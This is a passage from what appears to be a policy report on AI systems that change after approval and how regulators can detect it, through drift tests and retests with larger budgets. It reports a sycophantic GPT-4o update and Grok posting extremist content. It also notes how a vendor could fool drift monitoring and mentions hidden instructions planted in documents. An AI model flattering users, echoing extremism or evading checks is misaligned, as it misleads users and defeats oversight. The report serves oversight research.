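The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who then tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that was too eager to please ordinary users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

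Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

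OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little detail. Suppose a clinic had approved ChatGPT in March for drafting advice to patients. Over six days in April, its staff would have used the old model, the sycophantic model, the sycophantic model with new instructions, and then the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. If the clinic had tested the product on the first of each month, it would have found nothing wrong in April or May.

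OpenAI changed its release rules afterwards. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, subtle or not, and to list their known limitations. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI sets them itself, and customers still depend on it to notice which changes matter.

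### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested ways to break into a user's house. xAI said that its language model had not changed.

According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 caused Grok's bad posts. The update changed code that ran before a request reached the model, and it accidentally added a set of old instructions to what the model received. xAI noticed the posts the next morning, then removed and tested parts of the instructions to find which ones were responsible.

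xAI blamed three instructions in the update. The first was that the bot was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. The second was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, the bot tended to join in when a user posted something extremist. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company then deleted the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and began publishing the bot's new system prompt.

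In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave members of Congress the same account in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. She wrote that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that it had not affected other services using the model.

The company's account leaves out a change to Grok's public instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, before the offensive posts, xAI also told the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both sets of instructions pushed Grok in a similar direction, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the posts. xAI ran experiments to find the cause, but it has an obvious interest in blaming an accident and clearing its main product.

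If xAI is right, a reviewer comparing the weights from July 6 and July 8 would have found them identical. Testing the model through xAI's API wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it was in the bot's connection to X. A reviewer would have had to test the bot on X. A rule that applies only to new or modified models would not have covered the incident.

This was not Grok's only such incident that year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three in which X users got a version with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

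Days after the July posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. A group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could change the government version's answers on his own. The 2026 presidential memorandum on military AI addresses that worry by requiring government approval for material modifications.

### The argument over GPT-4's prime numbers

People had suspected for years that models changed without their knowledge. In 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse, and a study from Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm this.

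In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one task, they gave the models 500 prime and 500 composite numbers and asked whether each was prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 mostly skipped the reasoning and called almost every number composite. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June.

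*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, argues that this was a change in behaviour and that there was no evidence of lost capability. The earlier version had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. The reply added 500 composite numbers without small factors. On these, the March version of GPT-4 still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so both were guessing.

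Chen and colleagues' later test, which included composite numbers, doesn't refute this. They drew the composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that rejected those and called every other number prime would have scored about 84%, almost exactly the March result. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly rejected numbers divisible by 2 or 5, and they show it wrongly deciding that 4,323 isn't divisible by 3. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

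James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. He was right, and the reply acknowledges that changes in behaviour can ruin a product. If the benefits assistant stops listing missing documents unless staff ask in a different way, claimants don't benefit from the ability it still has.

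The distinction between behaviour and capability has also become less clear since 2023. The reply assumed that models get their capabilities from pretraining and that later training mainly changes how they use them. With reinforcement learning, an update after pretraining can now add capabilities too.

Comparing two sets of answers is also difficult because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A useful test has to distinguish a change in the model from this ordinary variation.

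### How to test whether the model has changed

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as the standard statistical question of whether two samples came from the same source. The benefits agency could use this method.

When the agency approves the assistant in 2024, it picks 25 invented claim files and has the assistant summarize each one ten times. It saves all 250 summaries as the reference sample. The agency must collect them at the time because nobody can generate more once the vendor retires the model.

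In 2026 the agency sends the same 25 files to the live service and again collects ten summaries of each. It has to use the same instructions and settings as before, or the test will detect its own changes.

It then compares summaries of the same file in pairs, counting the share of positions at which both have the same word. Let A be the average match between two reference summaries, B the average between two live ones, and C the average between a reference summary and a live one. The distance between the samples is

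D = A + B − 2C.

If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose A is 0.40, B is 0.42 and C is 0.35. Then D is 0.12, because summaries from different years resemble each other less than summaries from the same year.

The agency needs to know whether 0.12 could be due to chance. For each file, a computer randomly splits the 20 summaries into two new groups of ten. It calculates D for these groups and repeats the process 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give a distance of 0.12 or more, an unchanged model would produce such a result about 0.3% of the time.

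The agency should choose its false-alarm rate before it looks at the results. At 1%, this result counts as a change, but that rate applies to each test. An agency that ran the test every week would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.99^52 is about 0.41. If it ran the test every hour, it should expect nearly 90 false alarms a year. Frequent monitoring needs a much stricter threshold, or a second test before anyone acts.

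The test can also miss real changes. Gao and colleagues tried it on models they had quantized or watermarked (adjusted so that software can later recognise their output). With ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected the typical change 77.4% of the time. It nearly always detected a swap to a completely different model, but it missed about one swap in four when the replacement came from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 8B for Llama 3 8B. This matters for the benefits agency because its vendor is most likely to replace a model with a close relative.

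Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, and a test that had it continue Wikipedia passages still detected the change. Further training in one area tends to affect a model's output in others, so reviewers testing a model don't have to guess exactly what the vendor changed.

### What outside tests have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of them one company's version of a Llama model. Meta had published the models' weights, which provided a reliable reference. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain perhaps one of these. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

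Some differences were large. The search company Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers published their code and data so that others could check the results.

Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost of hourly checks would add up. Later methods are much cheaper because they use only the first token of an answer.

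The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some services report to customers. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and watched for a lasting shift in the probabilities. They set a strict threshold because the probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. They found 37 suspected changes, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year.

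Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, where customers might have expected the most stability. The researchers asked several hosting companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the same rule of three used for clean safety records, the true rate could still be as high as 3/6.9, or about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. But the result is decent evidence that OpenAI's pinned versions were fairly stable, and it fits with the GPT-4o incident, which happened in ChatGPT.

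The method depends on vendors choosing to report the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many vendors, did so. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models, which made such checks more expensive.

The 2026 method requires only the model's answers. It involves setting randomness to its minimum and searching for inputs on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. An unchanged model will keep giving both answers to these inputs. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

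Suppose the agency finds five such inputs and submits each one three times a day. A model that is still equally likely to give either answer will give three identical answers to one input a quarter of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the model has changed. If the answers are independent, it will do so on all five inputs only about once in a thousand days.

| Method | What it compares | Services tested | Result | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
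|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Whole answers | 31, against published weights | 11 differed | $146 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Probabilities of the first token | 189, for over four months | 37 suspected changes | $0.14 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | First token when the model is undecided | 53, for 23 days | 8 changed | $2.20 |

Chauvin and colleagues estimated the costs using GPT-4.1's prices. The results show that cost is no longer a good reason to leave an important service unmonitored. Whether silent updates are becoming more common is still unclear from these results, because the three studies tested different services and the newer methods detect smaller changes.

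Unofficial resellers may need the closest monitoring. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test, along with a method for identifying models, to "shadow APIs" that claim to offer well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of the official versions on both a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a service is genuine, because the test covers only the answers the researchers collected.

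### What an alarm would tell the benefits agency

Suppose the agency's weekly test comes back positive in March 2026, and a second test confirms it. The agency now has good evidence that the live service answers these 25 files differently from the approved one, but it doesn't know why. The vendor may have replaced the model, changed a filter or moved to new computer chips, and the agency can't determine which with any of the three methods.

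The measured distance between two versions also doesn't show whether the assistant has become more dangerous. Writing "applicant" wherever the old version wrote "claimant" could produce a large distance without doing any harm. If the new version occasionally drops the word "not" from a doctor's opinion, a claimant could lose a benefit even though the distance is tiny. Gao and colleagues found that distance only moderately predicted differences in accuracy on a programming test, accounting for about 39% of the variation.

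So an alarm is a reason to investigate further. The agency could rerun its 2024 accuracy tests, check whether the assistant has abilities it isn't supposed to have, and ask the vendor what happened. If the accuracy scores hadn't changed and the vendor explained that it had moved to new chips, the agency could reasonably keep using the assistant. If the vendor refused to answer, as some did in 2025, a full review would be the safer choice.

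A negative result is even easier to misread. If an update changes the assistant's behaviour on one claim in 10,000, the chance that the 25 test files include an affected claim is only about 0.25%. Asking for ten summaries of each file doesn't raise that chance. The 25 files also come from honest claimants, so they would reveal little about how the assistant responds to a fraudster who has hidden instructions in a medical report.

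The agency should test both the vendor's API and the complete assistant. A test of the API with fixed instructions would show changes on the vendor's side. A test of the complete assistant, through the screen that caseworkers use, would also catch changes by the agency's own staff, such as their deletion of two pages of cautious wording. If only the second test showed a change, the agency would know to check its own instructions, tools and filters first. Grok's failure on X would have shown up only in a test of the complete assistant.

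A dishonest vendor could cheat by recognising the test questions and sending them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere and the scandal would do more damage than admitting to an update. That seems right for large vendors, but less so for an anonymous reseller. The agency can make cheating harder by mixing its test files with real work and keeping some of the test files secret.

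### Why a vendor might update without notice

Vendors have good reasons for staying quiet about changes, and the best is security. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes the benefits assistant reveal other people's bank details. If the vendor announces a fix two weeks ahead, attackers learn that a flaw exists and how long they have to find it. Claimants are clearly better off if the vendor fixes the service first and explains later.

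Developers with nothing to hide may still need to change a model quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night, and a duty to notify every customer and wait for their approval would have kept the sycophantic version in use longer. Pinning can also delay fixes, because a customer who keeps exactly the old version may also keep its security holes.

Large services also adjust their hardware and software so often that customers would soon stop reading notices about each change. Chauvin and colleagues want companies to disclose any systematic change that affects a model's answers. That requirement is too broad for notices, since their methods can detect changes that no caseworker would notice, but it is reasonable for a public log. Vendors presumably keep such records anyway, and customers could check the log when a test detected a change.

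None of these reasons justifies permanent silence. A vendor could announce on the day of a security fix that it had changed a filter, then publish the details once attackers could no longer use them. It could give more detail in confidence to a regulator or a large public customer. The delay should have a fixed limit, because otherwise a vendor could hide any embarrassing change indefinitely by calling it a security matter.

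The agency could put this in its contract and also require the vendor to keep the previous version available for a few months after each replacement, unless that version is unsafe to run. The agency could then send both versions the same new claim files, including kinds of case that nobody had thought to save in 2024. It could also switch back if the new version turned out badly. OpenAI needed only about a day to undo its GPT-4o update because it still had the earlier version.

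## Capabilities that grow while the model stays the same

Even if the vendor had changed nothing since 2024, the benefits agency's assistant could do more today than it could then, because caseworkers may have found better ways to question it. The agency's weekly test would not detect this, because it repeats the same questions in the same way. This is the sixth escape route, and it may involve no event that anyone would think to report.

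### Compute-equivalent gain

The benefits of a better prompt and a new tool are hard to compare when each helps with a different task. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

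Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and p* with a better prompt. If a model without the better prompt needs training compute C′ to score p*, the gain from the better prompt is C′/C.

Their example of "chain of thought" prompting, in which the user shows the model how to reason in steps, used two versions of Google's PaLM, one with 62 billion weights and one with 540 billion, both trained on 780 billion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, training took about 2.9 × 10^23 operations for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10^24 for the larger. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding chain of thought to the smaller model helped more than moving to the larger one, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. The prompting required no training, though the answers took up to ten times as much computing to produce.

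That result is now out of date because developers train current models to reason before they answer, so asking them to adds little. Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains in newer models. Each of their estimates is also rough, because they worked from other people's published results and ran no experiments. A gain of 9 on school mathematics doesn't make a model nine times bigger in any general sense.

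### Prompts and tools

The caseworker who pasted ten old decisions into the assistant was using another technique from the survey, showing the model solved examples. With examples, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights beat the version with 175 billion on one set of language tests, a gain of more than 26. On two other tests the gain was about 2, and nobody could have predicted from the technique alone which tasks it would help with.

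A prompt like that is unlikely to trigger a novelty-based review, because the weights, instructions and tools are the same and the caseworker would not think she had modified anything. Anthropic's earlier policy accounted for better prompting only through its six-month schedule.

Tools are easier to notice because somebody has to connect them. Toolformer, a 2023 model with under 7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. It then beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. It got no better at translation, even with the translator.

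Teaching Toolformer to use tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Under the European Commission's test for modified models, whoever modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original compute, which is over 300 times what Toolformer needed. A rule that covers whole systems works better, since the agency's rule might count a new tool as a significant change. But it still relies on whoever adds the tool to tell the reviewers. The EU Code of Practice has a similar limit, because a customer can connect a tool without the developer knowing.

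### The software around the model

To do a long task, a model needs a program, called a scaffold or harness, that passes it information, carries out its actions and keeps track of what has happened. A good scaffold can make an old model perform like a newer one. One scaffold in the 2023 survey let GPT-3.5 explore several solutions and learn from its failures. With it, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with simple prompting on a programming test, using roughly 80 times the usual computation per answer.

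More recent evidence suggests that such gains can be small once the basic scaffold is decent. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 had the longer one with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

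METR also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. This is good evidence that commercial products had not unlocked abilities that evaluators were missing. But it covers two models and mostly software tasks, and METR points out that people normally use these products interactively, checking the work along the way.

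### More computing time

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the most thorough retests of released models with larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, with the same scaffold and far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

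| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
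| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the programming tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On TerminalBench, AISI reports a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so most of the benefit came before the usual stopping point. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget was tiny, and a much larger one still made almost no difference.

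A model got credit if any of its answers was right. This scoring overstates how useful the model is in an office where nobody can tell which answer is right, but it is a fairer measure of its usefulness to an attacker, who can often see at once whether a break-in has worked.

Hacking is also where larger token budgets seem to matter most. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the full budget cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which an ordinary criminal could afford. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside AISI's, also found that larger budgets helped. Both samples were fairly small.

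AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so a model can become more useful to an attacker just because it gets cheaper. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of just over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the vendor then halves its price, an attacker with the same money can buy twice as many tokens and gain about five more points. No rule treats a price cut as a new model, and a customer who pays for more attempts doesn't trigger a review either.

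### Seventy or a hundred per cent on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent case of one model getting two very different scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it and scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17, 2026. The Astra version got that score on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the ARC Prize announcement, which gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3%.

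The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long games instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version's best scores in September were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. When ARC Prize told that model to reason only a little, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

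OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% after engineers switched on two memory settings, without changing the weights. A rule requiring a full review of any model scoring above 25% would have covered this model only with the memory settings on.

A score therefore describes a model and a setup together, and neither setup gives the "true" figure. The standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies. The adapted setup is closer to what customers get, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a reviewer who wants to know what the product can do in an office should use that one. A reviewer assessing misuse should consider the best setup a determined attacker could build, which may be better than either.

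Companies have much more reason to look for hidden ability when a high score would be flattering than when it would be alarming. OpenAI looked into the settings because it was "puzzled" by a low score on a test it wanted to do well on. A low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge would have been good news, and the same engineers might well not have investigated it.

The 30-point gap is very weak evidence about danger, though. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Better memory might help a model through a long cyberattack as much as it helped with the puzzles, or it might add almost nothing, as was the case with larger budgets on HealthBench. Finding out would require testing the model on cyberattacks with both setups.

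Outsiders can also build a better setup. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. Strands is advertising its own product, and the two scores may cover different games because ARC Prize keeps some of its games private. Even if the real improvement was half as large, it came from outside Anthropic, and nothing prompted the company to review it.

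### Released weights

When a model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor has some control over how its capabilities grow. It can watch for suspicious use, limit how many tokens a customer buys, switch off a tool or retire the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses these controls over the copies. Even if it takes down the file, anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, share it and improve it indefinitely.

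Further training matters most here. Fine-tuning technically creates a different model, but the published file stays as the reviewers saw it, and the new version may exist only on one person's computer. Further training also needs little compute. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed took less than 1% of the original training compute, and removing safety training can take even less, as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. A private modification would not set off any trigger, whatever its threshold, unless the person who made it disclosed it.

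The people improving these models are often doing something harmless or useful. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in its June competition to Tufa Labs, whose entry had a small open model write and run Python programs to work out the games. This kind of tinkering makes published weights valuable, but the same approach could help a model plan an intrusion.

Reviewers of a model with published weights therefore have to judge, at release, what people might do with it for years. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protections at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. If a model would be dangerous at 50% on some test, and reviewers expect later techniques to add 12 points, they would act at 38%. The expected gain is hard to estimate. On the benchmarks in AISI's study, a larger budget added anything from nearly nothing to 12 points on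 average, and a larger budget is only one kind of improvement.

Publishing weights also makes old models easier to check. A researcher in 2030 will be able to test the exact file that somebody approved in 2026, whereas a vendor may have deleted its closed model by then. Open models have so far lagged behind closed ones, by four to eight months according to outside data in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Regulators can use that time to learn what a closed model of similar ability can do. This warning is short, and it applies to the models as tested, before anyone has improved them.

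### Changes in the surroundings

A system can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, chemists connected GPT-4 to liquid-handling laboratory equipment. The model could then plan a synthesis and have a robot carry out parts of it. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could already ask it about chemistry, but a mistake or a malicious request now had physical consequences.

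The change may happen in another organization's system. Suppose the benefits agency's letters go to a payments office, where a clerk reads each one before releasing money. In 2026 the payments office automates the clerk's job, and its new software pays out whenever a letter contains an approval code. The assistant still does exactly what it did in 2024, but if it writes the wrong code and the caseworker misses it, the money now goes out the same afternoon. The benefits agency has no change to report, and the payments office had no reason to think it was modifying an AI system.

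New users have a similar effect. If the agency lets claimants use the assistant directly, some of them will try to trick it, which the forty volunteers in 2024 had no reason to do. The 2024 OMB memo and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons both cover changes in a system's surroundings, but such rules need someone assigned to keep checking for those changes, because the payments office won't appear in the assistant's own records.

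### How much a review of new models would catch

Capability gains in an unchanged model arguably matter little, because new models improve so fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. A scaffold that doubled an old model's time horizon would therefore match about 3.6 months of progress in new models. METR's comparison of scaffolds found no gain close to that size.

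The pattern in hacking is similar. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI puts the doubling time at about half its earlier estimate of eight months, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 ahead of even that trend. AISI says both models came close to 100% on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, with only 2.5 million tokens each. A regulator with one team of testers would learn more by having it test those models than by having it check whether a 2024 model could do slightly better with a bigger budget.

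Older models also seem to have fewer capabilities left to discover. AISI and Irregular both found that extra budget helped models from before November 2025 less than it helped newer ones. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the two oldest models stopped improving earliest on advanced mathematics. Some models can't do a given task, however long they spend on it.

Whether a new model or a new setup raised ARC-AGI-3 scores more depends on which models one compares. Between July and September, OpenAI's listed score on the generic setup rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 55 points. Changing the setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. But the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored less than eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup. A review that covered the new version but not the new setup would have missed the larger change.

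The argument for reviewing only new models is persuasive for today's old models but will be weaker for future ones. Models approved in 2026 can make good use of token budgets that would not have helped their predecessors. In 2028 they will be legacy systems, and they may have many more undiscovered capabilities than a 2024 model has now. A launch review also detects only the capabilities it elicits. If testers stop at 2 million tokens, they will miss abilities that appear at 50 million, whether the model is new or old.

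Whether an old model has become dangerous matters more than how it compares with a new one. Suppose reviewers refuse approval to any assistant that can break into a test copy of the payments database more than 40% of the time. A model that succeeded 15% of the time in 2024 succeeds 45% of the time with the tools and budgets of 2026, while a new model succeeds 85% of the time. Reviewers stop the new model, but the old one keeps its approval even though it now exceeds the limit too. If the old model had reached only 25%, reviewing new models would have been enough.

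To find out which case is more common, evaluators would need to test an old model twice on dangerous tasks, first as the original reviewers did and then with the best prompts, tools, training and budget now available. They would also need to test a new model with the same current resources. The published retests come close to this design, but most use public benchmarks, and none gives a skilled team several months to improve a two-year-old model on an important task. If such teams repeatedly failed to push old models past the limits reviewers had set, it would be reasonable to concentrate on new models. Even a few successes with widely used models or published weights would be strong evidence against doing so.

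Records of real incidents would help regulators find harms that laboratory tests miss. If investigators noted which model was involved, when it was approved and what people had since connected to it, regulators could see how much harm comes from models that would never go through another launch review. They would also need to know how much each old model is still used, because a model involved in 5% of incidents is more worrying if it accounts for 1% of use than if it accounts for 20%.

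## Reviewing existing systems on a schedule, and what that costs

A system that never goes through another launch can still get another review if a rule sets a date for one. These rules are easiest to tell apart by what happens when someone misses the date.

Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers are due to review the assistant again on December 1 but don't have time. Under periodic review, caseworkers keep using it while the review is late, and claimants bear the risk of the delay, probably without knowing about it. If the approval expires on December 1, caseworkers have to stop using the assistant until somebody renews it, which gives the agency a strong reason to press the reviewers. Expiry puts an old product under the procedure that Huber described for new ones, in which nobody may use it without permission.

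A compliance deadline gives legacy systems until a certain day to meet a new rule. The EU set one for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Such a deadline applies only once, so a tool that met the rule on that day could change a great deal over the next ten years without facing another deadline.

Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on a review date. The agency tracks errors, complaints and appeals while people use the assistant, and must report to the reviewers when a figure passes a set limit. This can expose a fault within days, but only if the fault affects something the agency measures. If the assistant became good at breaking into payment records, complaints wouldn't rise until somebody used it for that.

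Governments have used dates to withdraw exemptions from older products, and pesticides have one of the longest records.

### Twenty years of old pesticides

In 1988 Congress ordered the EPA to re-examine every pesticide first registered before November 1984, using current science. Companies had to supply the missing studies. The EPA sorted about 1,150 active ingredients into 613 cases, according to its *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review*, and did not finish the last decisions until September 2008. It never reached a decision on 229 of the cases (37%) because every registration in them had ended first.

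The 37% includes pesticides that the programme removed without anyone learning whether they were safe. A company could lose a product's registration by not paying an annual fee, or give it up voluntarily. Some companies probably decided that an old product would never earn back the cost of new studies, as in Huber's example.

The EPA did best with limits on pesticide residues in food. A 1996 law gave it ten years to reassess 9,721 of these limits and told it to start with the pesticides that seemed most dangerous. Congress also expanded the fees that companies paid, mainly to speed up the review of old pesticides. The EPA completed 9,637 of the reassessments, or 99.1%, by the August 2006 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

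Changing the products themselves took much longer. After each decision, the EPA still had to check that every product containing the ingredient carried the new restrictions on its label. EPA's *Product Reregistration* (2009) gave 2014 as the completion date for this work, although 12,061 products were waiting and the agency had dealt with only 1,197 in the previous fiscal year, a pace at which it would have needed ten years. In 2016 the EPA still had 4,621 products waiting and had moved its goal for conventional pesticides to 2026. By then, companies or the EPA had cancelled 11,702 of the 24,975 products in the programme, nearly half.

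An AI review can stall at the same point. If reviewers decide that the benefits assistant needs a new filter, claimants are no safer until somebody installs it, so a schedule needs a date for the fix as well as for the decision.

The next round of pesticide reviews had a weaker deadline. The EPA was supposed to review 726 cases by October 1, 2022. A few days before that date, EPA (2022) announced that pesticides without a finished review could stay on the market. The EPA's programme page later reported final or interim decisions for all but 144 cases. Congress moved the deadline to September 30, 2026. In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, counted only about 150 final decisions and opposed a bill that would postpone the deadline to 2031. The two counts can both be right, because most of the EPA's decisions were interim.

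A policy specialist at the group argued that the agency never acts boldly "without a real deadline staring them in the face". The 2006 result supports this, but the 2022 deadline was also set by law. Manufacturers had little to fear if the agency missed it, since their products stayed on sale either way.

### Sixty-two thousand chemicals

Industrial chemicals had a larger exemption. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it let about 62,000 existing substances stay on the market without a review. The EPA could still restrict one, but it had to justify the restriction itself, and in 1991 a court threw out most of its ban on asbestos.

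In 2016 Congress amended the law to require reviews of existing chemicals, with deadlines. The EPA must keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way at a time, and each may take up to three and a half years, so the minimum pace is about six a year. At that pace, even if only 1% of the original 62,000 chemicals needed a full evaluation, the agency would take more than a century to finish.

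GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), from the congressional audit office, found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing existing and new chemicals since 2016, partly because it had planned its workforce poorly. An evaluation also doesn't restrict a chemical by itself. In 2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, the EPA still had to finalize rules for three chemicals and propose rules for fourteen others. Companies were also waiting for a court decision on the newer rule against chrysotile asbestos, fifty years after the original exemption.

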